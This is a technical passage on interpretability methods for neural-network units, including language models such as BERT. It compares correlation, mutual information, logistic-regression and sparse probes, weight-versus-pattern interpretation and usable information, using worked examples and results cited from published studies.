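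The problem is severe in large groups. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) compares the Gaussian method with a linear probe trained on randomly changing subsets of units, so that one set of weights would work for every subset. The table gives the average normalized estimates for random groups of BERT units across 29 language-attribute combinations.

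| Units in group | Gaussian | Linear probe trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | −3.97 | 0.31 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.54 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.69 |
| 768 | −1067.08 | 0.71 |

The Gaussian method was often the more accurate of the two and usually picked the right value, but it was overconfident when it was wrong. If it gives the correct value for a single word a probability of one in a million, that adds about 20 bits to the remaining uncertainty, and small misfits in hundreds of units can multiply to give far smaller probabilities. The averages also vary greatly between attributes, so a few extreme cases probably account for much of the collapse. For small groups of well-chosen units, the Gaussian bound was slightly tighter than the linear probe's.

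An easier method is to score each unit separately and keep the best few. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists mutual information among the scores that researchers use this way to choose neurons for a small probe. This method needs only single-unit estimates, but it can select several units that carry the same information, and it cannot find units that are informative only together.

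### Does it treat all relations alike?

The main theoretical argument for mutual information is that it does not favour relations of a particular shape. In 2011, Reshef and colleagues introduced the term equitability for the property of giving similar scores to equally noisy relations of different types. They measured noise by R², the squared correlation between the noisy data and the underlying curve. They argued that mutual information lacks this property and proposed the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which searches over many ways of binning two variables and normalizes the result.

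Kinney and Atwal proved that no useful measure can satisfy a strict version of this requirement. Their model lets the noise depend on the height of the curve, so the same data can be described as a noisy straight line or as some other noisy curve. These descriptions give different values of R², but a measure computed from the data alone gives only one score. That score could be a function of R² in every case only if it were constant.

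They proposed self-equitability instead, which requires a measure to give x and f(x) the same score with y whenever y depends on x only through f(x). Mutual information meets this condition because processing one variable can never add information about another. In the SELECT example, the label depends on the activation only through whether it equals 0.5. Replacing the activation with a yes-or-no variable for whether it equals 0.5 leaves mutual information at 0.69 bits but raises the correlation from 0 to 0.87.

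Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015), in *Equitability, interval estimation, and statistical power*, replied that the proof relies on an extremely permissive model of noise and rules out only perfect equitability. A measure that comes close would still be useful. A companion paper, *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*, found a newer estimator of MIC, also their own, more equitable than the alternatives in 32 of 36 settings. The nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information was the most equitable in the other four. Kinney and Atwal had found mutual information more equitable than MIC in simulations with 5,000 data points and k = 1. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to concern estimation from limited data.

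Ding and Li (2013), in *Copula Correlation*, object to mutual information itself. If one variable determines the other exactly in some share of the data and the rest is noise, they want a score equal to that share. Mutual information between continuous variables is infinite however small the share is. With a binary concept label it is finite, but the objection still applies. If an on-off unit matches a balanced label on half of the inputs and is on or off with equal probability on the rest, its mutual information with the label is 0.19 bits, whereas its correlation is 0.5.

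Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied the equitability argument to neural networks in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, using it to justify comparing layers and models by mutual information. They measured how much information hidden states keep about input words, not about concept labels. For concept labels, mutual information has a drawback because it ignores the shape of the relationship between unit and label. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it can directly use a unit that rises with the concept. But a layer of units that replace negative values with zero would need at least two of them to isolate the middle value of the SELECT unit. Mutual information counts both kinds of information equally, so it is better for measuring whether information is present than how easily the network could use it.

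### Weighted pointwise mutual information

A score with a similar name comes from CLIP-Dissect, a method that Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022 to assign text labels to units in image networks. The method needs no human annotations because CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, supplies the probability that each candidate label fits each image.

Pointwise mutual information concerns one combination of outcomes rather than the average over all of them. For a label t and the set B of images that activate a unit most strongly, it is log p(t|B) − log p(t), which is high if the label fits those images much better than it fits images in general. The weighted version adds a parameter λ:

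score(t) = log p(t|B) − λ · log p(t)

CLIP-Dissect computes the first term by summing the log-probabilities of the label over the images in B. A "soft" variant gives each image a probability of belonging to B instead of using a cutoff.

The weight λ controls how strongly the score favours specific labels. For simplicity, suppose p(t|B) is a single probability. If "animal" has a probability of 0.9 for the top images and 0.2 overall, and "dog" has 0.6 for the top images and 0.05 overall, then "animal" scores higher when λ is below about 0.29 and "dog" scores higher above that. At λ = 1, a label with a probability of only 0.02 for the top images would score higher than both if its overall probability were 0.001. A smaller λ reduces this preference for obscure labels.

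The CLIP-Dissect score differs from the mutual information between the unit and the concept. Mutual information averages pointwise values over all inputs, so each combination of activation and label counts in proportion to how often it occurs. In the SELECT table, the pointwise value is 1.10 bits for an activation of 0.5 inside SELECT, −2.07 bits for 0.5 outside it, and 0.74 bits for each of the other two combinations that occur. The CLIP-Dissect score depends mainly on the inputs with the highest activations, can be negative, and is not capped by the label's entropy. It can rank labels for one unit, but it does not measure how many bits the unit's activation provides about a concept.

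## Logistic-regression probes on groups of units

For a large group of units, fitting a logistic-regression probe is much easier than estimating mutual information. The probe has one weight w_j for each unit and a bias b, and it turns the weighted sum of the activations, z, into a probability q that the concept is present:

z = b + w_1·a_1 + … + w_d·a_d

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the earlier example of five concepts stored in two units, neither unit had a correlation stronger than −0.57 with concept C. A probe on both units, with weights of −16.2 and 11.8 and a bias of −13, gives q = 0.999 for C and 0.001 for each of its two neighbours. If a label has several values, such as parts of speech, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value.

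### Fitting and scoring

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all inputs, where the loss on an input is −ln q if the concept is present and −ln(1 − q) if it is absent. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the concept is present and 2.30 if it is absent. If some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, as in the five-concept example, multiplying all its weights by a number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. The size of the weights then depends on when training stops, unless the analyst adds a penalty for large weights.

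A typical analysis has five steps:

1. Run the network on the labelled inputs and record the activations of the chosen units. If the label applies to a whole passage, average each unit's activations over the passage.
2. Divide the inputs into training, validation and test sets. All characters of one query should go into the same set, because neighbouring characters have similar activations.
3. Standardize each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training set.
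4. Fit the weights on the training set and choose the strength of any penalty on the validation set.
5. Score the probe on the test set.

By default, Sellam and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation. Each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and the score is the average of the five results. They also merge the probes for all concepts into one network with one output per concept. This saves time without changing the scores, because the outputs share no weights.

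Accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts. A probe that always predicts "absent" is 99% accurate for a concept present in 1% of inputs. F1 avoids this problem, but it also depends on prevalence. A probe that always predicts "present" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence. This baseline is 0.57 for SELECT and 0.02 for a concept with a prevalence of 1%, so an F1 of 0.6 is barely above the baseline for SELECT but far above it for the rarer concept.

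The two components of F1, precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected), are also informative separately. Gurnee and colleagues explain that high recall with low precision suggests that the units respond to something broader than the concept, or to unrelated things as well. High precision with low recall suggests that the units respond to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French. Gurnee and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight in the loss, but an analyst can increase the weight of the positive class, which raises recall and lowers precision.

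### What a coefficient means

The group's score measures how well the probe predicts the concept, while a unit's coefficient w measures that unit's effect on the probe's output. If the unit's activation rises by 1 and all other activations in the group stay the same, the probe's odds for the concept are multiplied by e^w. Because the other activations are held fixed, the coefficient depends on which units are in the group.

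Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that coefficients can be misleading. Their subject is brain recordings, where measurement channels such as electrodes correspond to units. Suppose one channel records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

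In another of their examples, restated here with units in place of channels, the unit unrelated to the concept gets the larger weight. Unit 1 has an average activation of 1.5 with the concept and −1.5 without it, while unit 2 averages 0 in both cases. Within each class, the activations are jointly Gaussian, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so unit 2 tends to be high when unit 1 is lower than usual for that class. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal logistic-regression weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. If the concept is present in half of the inputs, this gives the following coefficients.

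| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3 | 0 |
| Coefficient in a probe on that unit alone | 2.9 | 0 |
| Coefficient in a probe on both units | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| Coefficient in a probe on both units, standardized | 12.9 | 5.5 |

Unit 2 has a large coefficient because its activation helps cancel the noise in unit 1. Adding twice unit 2's activation to unit 1's reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the mean difference at 3. Accuracy rises from 93% with unit 1 alone to 99% with both, although accuracy with unit 2 alone is no better than chance.

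The last two rows show the effect of scale. If the activations of unit 2 were ten times as large, its raw coefficient would be 1.4 instead of 14.3, and the predictions would be the same. Standardizing removes this dependence on scale and here reverses the order of the two units. But unit 2 still has a substantial coefficient, because standardizing does not change how the units vary together.

### Penalties and correlated units

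Penalties on the weights keep a probe from fitting accidents of the training data. They add two terms to the loss:

λ1 · Σ|w_j| + λ2 · Σw_j²

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. The two penalties treat redundant units very differently. If two units are identical, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, W. The L2 term is W² if one unit has all the weight and W²/2 if each has half, so an L2 penalty splits the weight equally. The L1 term is W for any split between them, so small differences between the units can determine the split. If one unit's activations are always 10% larger than the other's, it can make the same contribution with a smaller weight, so an L1 penalty gives the other unit a weight of zero. When two units are only nearly identical, chance can determine which one gets the weight,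 and a new sample of inputs may change the result.

A small coefficient therefore does not necessarily mean that a unit is weakly related to the concept. Under an L1 penalty, a unit with a coefficient of zero may predict the concept almost as well as the unit selected in its place. An L2 penalty splits the weight equally among ten identical units, so all ten can have smaller coefficients than a less informative unit that has no duplicates.

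Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used L1 and L2 penalties together, a method known as the elastic net. They were studying neurons in translation and language models and expected to find both specialized neurons and groups that share a property. To choose the penalty strengths, they tried a grid of values on English part-of-speech tags. The probe was 94.0% accurate without penalties, 82.8% with only an L1 penalty of 0.001, and 93.7% with only an L2 penalty of 0.001. They chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.4%.

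Raising the L2 strength from 0 to 0.0001 changed accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so a search based on accuracy gives little reason to choose one value in that range over another, even if the values produce different rankings of neurons.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a way to find out which units vary with the concept that a probe has extracted. They write each unit's activation as a multiple of the probe's output z plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with z:

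a_j = g_j · z + remainder

Taking the covariance of both sides with z eliminates the remainder and gives

g_j = cov(a_j, z) / var(z)

The numbers g_j form the activation pattern. In matrix form, g = Σ_a·w / var(z), where Σ_a is the covariance matrix of the activations over all inputs. In the two-unit example, Σ_a has variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, so unit 1's covariance with the output is proportional to 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, and unit 2's to −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. The pattern correctly shows that only unit 1 varies with the concept. The weights are proportional to the pattern if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but real activations rarely meet both conditions.

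Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated recordings from 64 channels in a square grid. They placed a signal in two corners and a much stronger distractor in one of those corners and a third, then added noise. For each of 100 data sets with 1,000 samples, they compared several scores with the signal's true strength in each channel.

| Score for each channel | Correlation with the true pattern |
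|---|---|
| Probe weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Probe weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Probe weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns from any of the three probes | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three kinds of probe gave large weights to the corner that contained only the distractor. These weights were so stable across repetitions that a significance test would have found them different from zero. Haufe and colleagues conclude that penalties do not make weights interpretable. But the penalties did bring the weights closer to the truth here. One likely reason is that a very strong L2 penalty makes the weights nearly proportional to each unit's covariance with the label.

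Each unit's plain covariance with the label did as well as the patterns because the two are approximately proportional for a logistic-regression probe and exactly proportional for a linear probe fitted by least squares. With a binary label, the covariance is also proportional to the mean difference, so both rank units in the same order. An analyst who wants to know which units vary with a labelled concept can therefore usually compute the mean difference and skip the probe.

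Correlation scored lower partly because the test measured how well each method recovered the strength of the signal, and correlation also depends on the noise in each channel. Haufe and colleagues mention that correlation can be preferable when a very large artefact is slightly related to the label, because the artefact's covariance with the label can exceed that of a weak but reliable signal.

The transformation cannot correct a bad probe, because any noise left in the output also appears in the pattern. It also cannot separate concepts that tend to occur together. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a brain-imaging study that uses the transformation, relies only on the size of the pattern values because penalties and correlated sources can still affect their signs.

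A pattern describes how activations depend on the concept, whereas weights describe how to read the concept from activations. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, make the same distinction between encoders, which predict activations from concepts, and decoders, which predict concepts from activations. They recommend encoders for comparing sets of concepts because, when two sets are equally easy to decode, the one that explains more of the variance in the activations is probably closer to what the network represents. Decoders ignore variance unrelated to the label, so a probe can score highly on a concept that explains very little of the variance in its units' activations.

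### Ranking units by weight

The simplest way to rank units with a probe is to sort them by the absolute value of their coefficients. Dalvi and colleagues call this linguistic correlation analysis, although it computes no correlation coefficient. For a label such as "verb", they keep the top neurons that together account for a chosen share of the total absolute weight. If four neurons have weights of 4, −3, 2 and 1, the first two account for 70%.

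For a whole set of labels, such as all parts of speech, they start with a very small share and collect the top neurons for each label. They then gradually raise the share, adding newly selected neurons to the end of the list. A neuron that matters greatly for one rare tag can therefore rank near the top even if it has little weight for the others. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues later studied individual neurons in BERT, XLNet and other pretrained models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020).

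This method takes its weights from a probe that uses all the units, so the top few may not work well without the rest. In the two-unit example, unit 2 ranks first by raw coefficient, but a probe restricted to that unit performs at chance. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a milder version of this problem. With small sets of neurons, a linear probe was more accurate on neurons selected by the Gaussian greedy search described earlier than on those with the largest weights in a full linear probe. With larger sets, it was more accurate on the neurons selected by weight.

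They also criticize the usual test of a ranking, which is to train the same type of probe on the top k neurons and report its accuracy. That accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe. In some of their cases, a Gaussian probe given its neurons from worst to best was more accurate than a linear probe given its own best neurons. A fair comparison of two rankings therefore uses the same type of probe for both.

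### Sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. It addresses the weakness directly, because fitting it means finding a small group of units that works well without the others. For k = 1, this group is the single most predictive unit. The number of possible groups grows quickly with k, and 768 units contain about 2.2 trillion groups of five. Finding the best group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

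Most methods therefore choose the units by a simpler rule and then train a new probe on only those units. Gurnee and colleagues list three such rules: choosing the units with the largest mean differences, the highest mutual information, or the largest weights in an L1-penalized probe. They also list two more elaborate methods.

One method is iterative pruning, also called adaptive thresholding. It trains a probe on many units, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, trains a new probe on these, and repeats until k units are left. Retraining helps with redundant units. Suppose two identical units each have a weight of 0.6 under an L2 penalty and a third, less informative unit has 0.8. Keeping only the top unit in one step selects the third. Pruning to two units first removes one of the duplicates, and retraining then raises the other's weight to nearly 1.2, so the next step keeps it.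 The method also produces a probe for each group size it passes through, but it never reconsiders a unit that it has removed.

The other is optimal sparse probing, which can prove that no group of k candidate units has a lower training loss. It relies on an algorithm from Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. They represent a group by a list s with a 1 for each included unit and a 0 for each of the others. For each list, c(s) is the lowest loss, including an L2 penalty, that any weights on that group can achieve. They prove that c is convex if the entries of s may also take values between 0 and 1. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so evaluating one group gives a lower limit on the loss of every other group. The algorithm works as follows:

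1. Choose a starting group, for example from an L1-penalized probe, and compute its loss and tangent plane.
2. Find the group of at most k units for which the highest of the planes so far is as low as possible. No group can have a loss below this value.
3. Compute the actual loss and tangent plane of that group, and add the plane to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lower limit reaches the lowest loss found so far.

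At that point, the group with the lowest loss is optimal. The algorithm always ends because the number of groups is finite, but it can take a long time. Bertsimas and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 1,000 features, 30 of them relevant. It reached its three-minute limit when there were few examples and finished within seconds when there were many. It usually found the best group early and spent much of its time proving that no other group was better.

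In the same tests, when cross-validation chose the number of features, the L1-penalized classifier found all the relevant ones but kept including irrelevant ones, however much data it had. On gene-expression data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, the two methods performed nearly equally well, but the exact method used 50 genes and the L1-penalized one used 171. An L1-penalized probe can therefore include far more units than a concept requires.

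Gurnee and colleagues applied the algorithm to a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, and then trained a logistic-regression probe on the selected neurons. To save time, they considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer and stopped the search after 60 seconds, which it often reached for larger k. When the search does complete the proof, the proof covers only those 50 neurons, one strength of the L2 penalty and the training data. A unit that only cancels noise, such as unit 2 above, has a mean difference of zero, so it would probably never be among the candidates.

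They recommend the mean difference when speed matters, iterative pruning for trying many group sizes, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee is needed. In their comparison, selecting units by mean difference took about 0.3 seconds instead of 53 and gave nearly the same F1.

### Assumptions

A linear probe works only if a weighted sum of the units' activations can reveal the concept. It fails on the earlier SELECT unit, whose activation is 0.5 inside the keyword and either 0 or 1 almost everywhere else. It also fails on the pair of on-off units when the concept is present only if exactly one of them is active. Ivanova and colleagues note that many neuroscientists justify the restriction to weighted sums by arguing that the next brain region reads its input linearly, but object that most transformations between layers in language models are nonlinear. Even so, each unit in a standard layer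 starts by computing a weighted sum, so a linear probe is a reasonable model of what one such unit could detect in a single step.

A linear probe may also fail because the analyst has labelled the wrong version of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could recover whether a square held a black or a white piece, but linear ones could not. Later work found that a linear probe succeeded when the label was whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Colour depends on both that label and whose turn it is, just as the concept in the on-off pair depends on both units, so a weighted sum of the two cannot recover it.

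The opposite error is also possible. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" in separate directions, a linear probe can detect red triangles by adding the two and setting a high cut-off, even though the model has no representation of "red triangle" as such.

Probes also need enough labelled inputs. A probe on 500 units can fit any labelling of 501 inputs perfectly, unless their activation vectors all lie in one hyperplane, so a high training score on a small data set is not evidence that the units encode the concept. Testing on held-out inputs can detect this overfitting, but if the same words appear in both sets, it won't detect a probe that has memorized each word's label, so researchers also use control tasks.

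The choice of inputs without the concept matters as much as their number. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect only names of people if the other inputs are random words, or only political content if all the inputs are people's names. Including both non-political people and political text that names nobody would help rule out these alternatives.

The analyst chooses the group of units before fitting the probe, so a low score for one layer does not rule out the concept in another layer or in a combination of layers. Larger groups have an advantage because extra units give the probe more ways to extract the concept or cancel noise. A comparison between layers of different widths should therefore use the same number of units from each.

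## When the three measures agree and when they must disagree

Correlation, mutual information and a logistic-regression probe rank units in the same order if each unit's activations are normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in every class.

### Bell curves of equal width

Suppose a unit's activation is Gaussian with mean m1 when the concept is present, mean m0 when it is absent, and standard deviation σ in both cases. The standardized gap between the two means is Cohen's d = (m1 − m0)/σ. Assume d is positive, since a negative d only reverses signs.

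McGrath and Meyer write the correlation as a function of d and the prevalence p:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

At a fixed p, r rises with d.

Mutual information also rises with d. Dividing the activation by σ turns it into d times the label, plus a constant and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. For this standard model of a noisy communication channel, Guo, Shamai and Verdú prove in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* that the rate at which mutual information, in natural units, increases with d² is half the mean squared error of the best possible estimate of the label. This error is always positive because the two bell curves always overlap, so mutual information always increases with d.

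For the probe, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the concept for an activation a:

ln(p/(1 − p)) + [(a − m0)² − (a − m1)²] / (2σ²)

The two a² terms cancel, leaving a constant plus a·(m1 − m0)/σ². A logistic-regression probe on this one unit therefore has the right form, and its ideal coefficient is d/σ. If the analyst first divides the activation by σ, the ideal coefficient is d.

The table gives the scores for a concept present in half of the inputs.

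| Standardized gap d | Correlation | Mutual information | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.04 bits | 60% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.16 bits | 69% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.49 bits | 84% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.76 bits | 93% |

This agreement holds when ranking units for one concept, but it may not hold when ranking concepts for one unit, because prevalence then varies. For example, a concept present in half of inputs with a gap of 0.5 has a higher correlation (0.24 against 0.11) and higher mutual information (0.044 bits against 0.009) than a concept present in 2% of inputs with a gap of 0.8. The rarer concept has the larger probe coefficient and the higher mutual information as a share of label entropy (0.06 against 0.04).

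The agreement extends to groups of units if the units are also independent of each other within each class. Each unit then keeps the same coefficient whichever other units the probe includes, and the squared gaps add up. The best group of k units is therefore the k units with the largest gaps, so an analyst can find it without fitting a joint probe. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example with two variables that are independent within each class, each with a gap of 2. Averaging these seemingly redundant variables reduces the noise, which raises the gap to 2.83 and accuracy from 84% to 92%.

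If the two curves have different widths, the a² terms no longer cancel, and a linear probe misses some of the information in the activation about the concept. Units that output zero on most inputs, or that respond to several concepts, also don't produce bell curves of equal width.

### Six units and one label

A small example with exact scores shows how much the measures can disagree. Each of eight equally likely inputs has a label Y, which is 1 if the concept is present, and a nuisance variable N, which ranges from 0 to 3 and is independent of Y. Six units respond as follows.

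| Y | N | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A equals the label except when N is 0. Unit B is 0 when the concept is absent and −1 or 1 when it is present, depending on whether N is even or odd. Unit C is Y + N, and unit D is N alone. Unit E is 1 when N is odd, and unit F is 1 when exactly one of Y and E is 1.

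| Units | Correlation | Mutual information | Accuracy of logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| B | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
| C | 0.41 | 0.25 bits | 63% |
| D | 0 | 0 bits | 50% |
| E | 0 | 0 bits | 50% |
| F | 0 | 0 bits | 50% |
| C and D | – | 1 bit | 100% |
| E and F | – | 1 bit | 50% |

Correlation ranks A above C, while mutual information ranks C above A. For either output of unit A, 0 or 1, one label is three times as likely as the other. Unit C determines the label on the two of eight inputs where it outputs 0 or 4, and gives no information about the label on the other six. Mutual information weights certainty heavily, so C scores higher. But A is better for classifying all the inputs, since the best guess from A is right 75% of the time, compared with 63% from C. C is better for picking out a few inputs without error.

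Unit B, like the earlier SELECT unit, has the same average activation in both classes. The probe that minimizes the average loss gives B a weight of zero and outputs a probability of 0.5 for every input. A cut-off at an activation of 0.5 would classify six of the eight inputs correctly. Logistic regression does not find this cut-off because any nonzero weight that improves the probability for an activation of 1 worsens it by more for an activation of −1.

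Units C and D show the opposite pattern. Unit D contains no information about the label, so every per-unit measure ranks it last. But C − D = Y, so a probe with a weight of 10 on C, a weight of −10 on D and a bias of −5 gives a probability of 0.993 that Y = 1 when Y is 1, and 0.007 when Y is 0. D's weight is as large in magnitude as C's, like that of the heartbeat channel in Haufe and colleagues' example. Discarding units with low individual scores before fitting the probe would remove D and reduce the probe's accuracy to 63%.

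Units E and F pose the same problem as the two on-off units earlier. Only joint mutual information or a nonlinear probe reveals the 1 bit they carry together. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed similar cases with Gaussian noise to show that filtering variables by individual score can remove useful ones.

### From a probe's loss to a bound on information

The lower bound on mutual information that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues get from a Gaussian model holds for any probe and any activations. Let p(y|a) be the true probability of label y given the activations a, and let q(y|a) be the probe's probability. The probe's expected cross-entropy is the average of −log2 q(y|a) over all inputs, which is its training loss converted to bits and averaged over the whole population. For each input,

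−log2 q(y|a) = −log2 p(y|a) + log2 [p(y|a) / q(y|a)]

The average of the first term on the right is the conditional entropy H(Y|A). The average of the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It cannot be negative. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the average of ln(q/p) is at most the average of q/p minus 1. The average of q/p is at most 1, because the probe's probabilities add up to 1. So the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|A), and

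I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

In the example, H(Y) is 1 bit. The best logistic probe on unit A outputs 0.75 or 0.25, which are the true probabilities. Its cross-entropy is 0.81 bits, so the bound is 0.19 bits, which equals the mutual information. For unit C, the true probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 4. A logistic curve cannot take this shape, and the best one gives 0.18, 0.32, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.82, with a cross-entropy of 0.87 bits. The bound is 0.13 bits, about half of the true 0.25. For unit B, the bound is zero although the mutual information is 1 bit.

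The bound depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. A probe on unit A that output 0.99 and 0.01 would still be right 75% of the time, but its cross-entropy would be 1.67 bits and its bound −0.67 bits. The analyst must measure cross-entropy on held-out inputs, because overfitting would otherwise inflate the bound.

### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing a representation means estimating its mutual information with a label. Each probe then gives a lower bound on that information, and the highest bound is closest to the true value. They conclude that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

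This contradicts the common preference for simple probes, which comes from the worry that a complex probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two are the same in information-theoretic terms, because learning the task means approximating p(y|a). In the example above, a nonlinear probe on unit B or on E and F would reach 1 bit, which is how much information the units contain.

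Their second conclusion undermines the first. Processing can never add information about a label, so a sentence S, its representation R(S) and the sentence that one could recover from that representation satisfy

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R(S)) ≥ I(T; R⁻¹(R(S))) = I(T; S)

where T is a linguistic label, such as a part of speech. The first and last quantities are identical, so all of them are equal. The representation contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence, whatever the label is. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the model.

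The proof assumes that different sentences never have the same representation. Pimentel and colleagues argue that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only language models, which predict each word from the preceding ones. With smooth activation functions and random initial weights, two different prompts have the same final hidden state with probability zero, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of tests on six models without finding a collision, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's hidden states.

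The proof covers untrained models, so mutual information between a whole layer and a label cannot distinguish a model that has learned grammar from one with random weights. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, which Ivanova and colleagues describe as "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but this would not mean that the retina recognizes objects.

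Despite the theorem, mutual information can still be useful for single units or small groups. Unit D carries no information about Y, although the eight inputs do and the six units together still determine Y. Differences between the scores of small groups can therefore reflect properties of the network.

Pimentel and colleagues also tested how much information a multilingual version of BERT adds beyond the word alone. For each of eleven languages, they trained multilayer probes on BERT's representations and on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. English part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT.

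The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The true difference cannot be negative, since BERT's representation determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to probes that had too little data to learn this mapping. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the label entropy. These results show that even powerful probes measure how easily one can extract information, as well as how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction.

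### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers such a definition. Its first example is an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. For anyone with limited computing power, though, the encrypted version is nearly useless.

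Their remedy is to specify which functions may read the data. Let V be a family of functions that turn activations into probabilities for the label, such as all logistic-regression probes. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(A → Y) = (lowest cross-entropy in V without the activations) − (lowest cross-entropy in V with them)

The family must include functions that ignore the activations. Access to the activations then cannot make the best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative.

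If V contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear functions that predict the label with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it gives R², the share of the label's variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by that variance. For a single unit, R² is the squared correlation. If V contains logistic functions, it gives the bound from the previous derivation for the best possible logistic probe. The three families of measures therefore differ in which functions of the activations they allow. The table applies all three to the example, where each score has a maximum of 1.

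| Units | Linear, Gaussian errors (R²) | Logistic (bits) | Any function (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E and F | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A ranks above C for linear and logistic functions, and C ranks above A only when the function is unrestricted. The ranking reverses because the allowed functions differ, so neither ranking is wrong.

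Usable information can also increase with processing. Squaring unit B's activation gives the label exactly, which leaves mutual information at 1 bit but raises the logistic score from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violations of the rule that processing cannot add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the rule still holds for Shannon information, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

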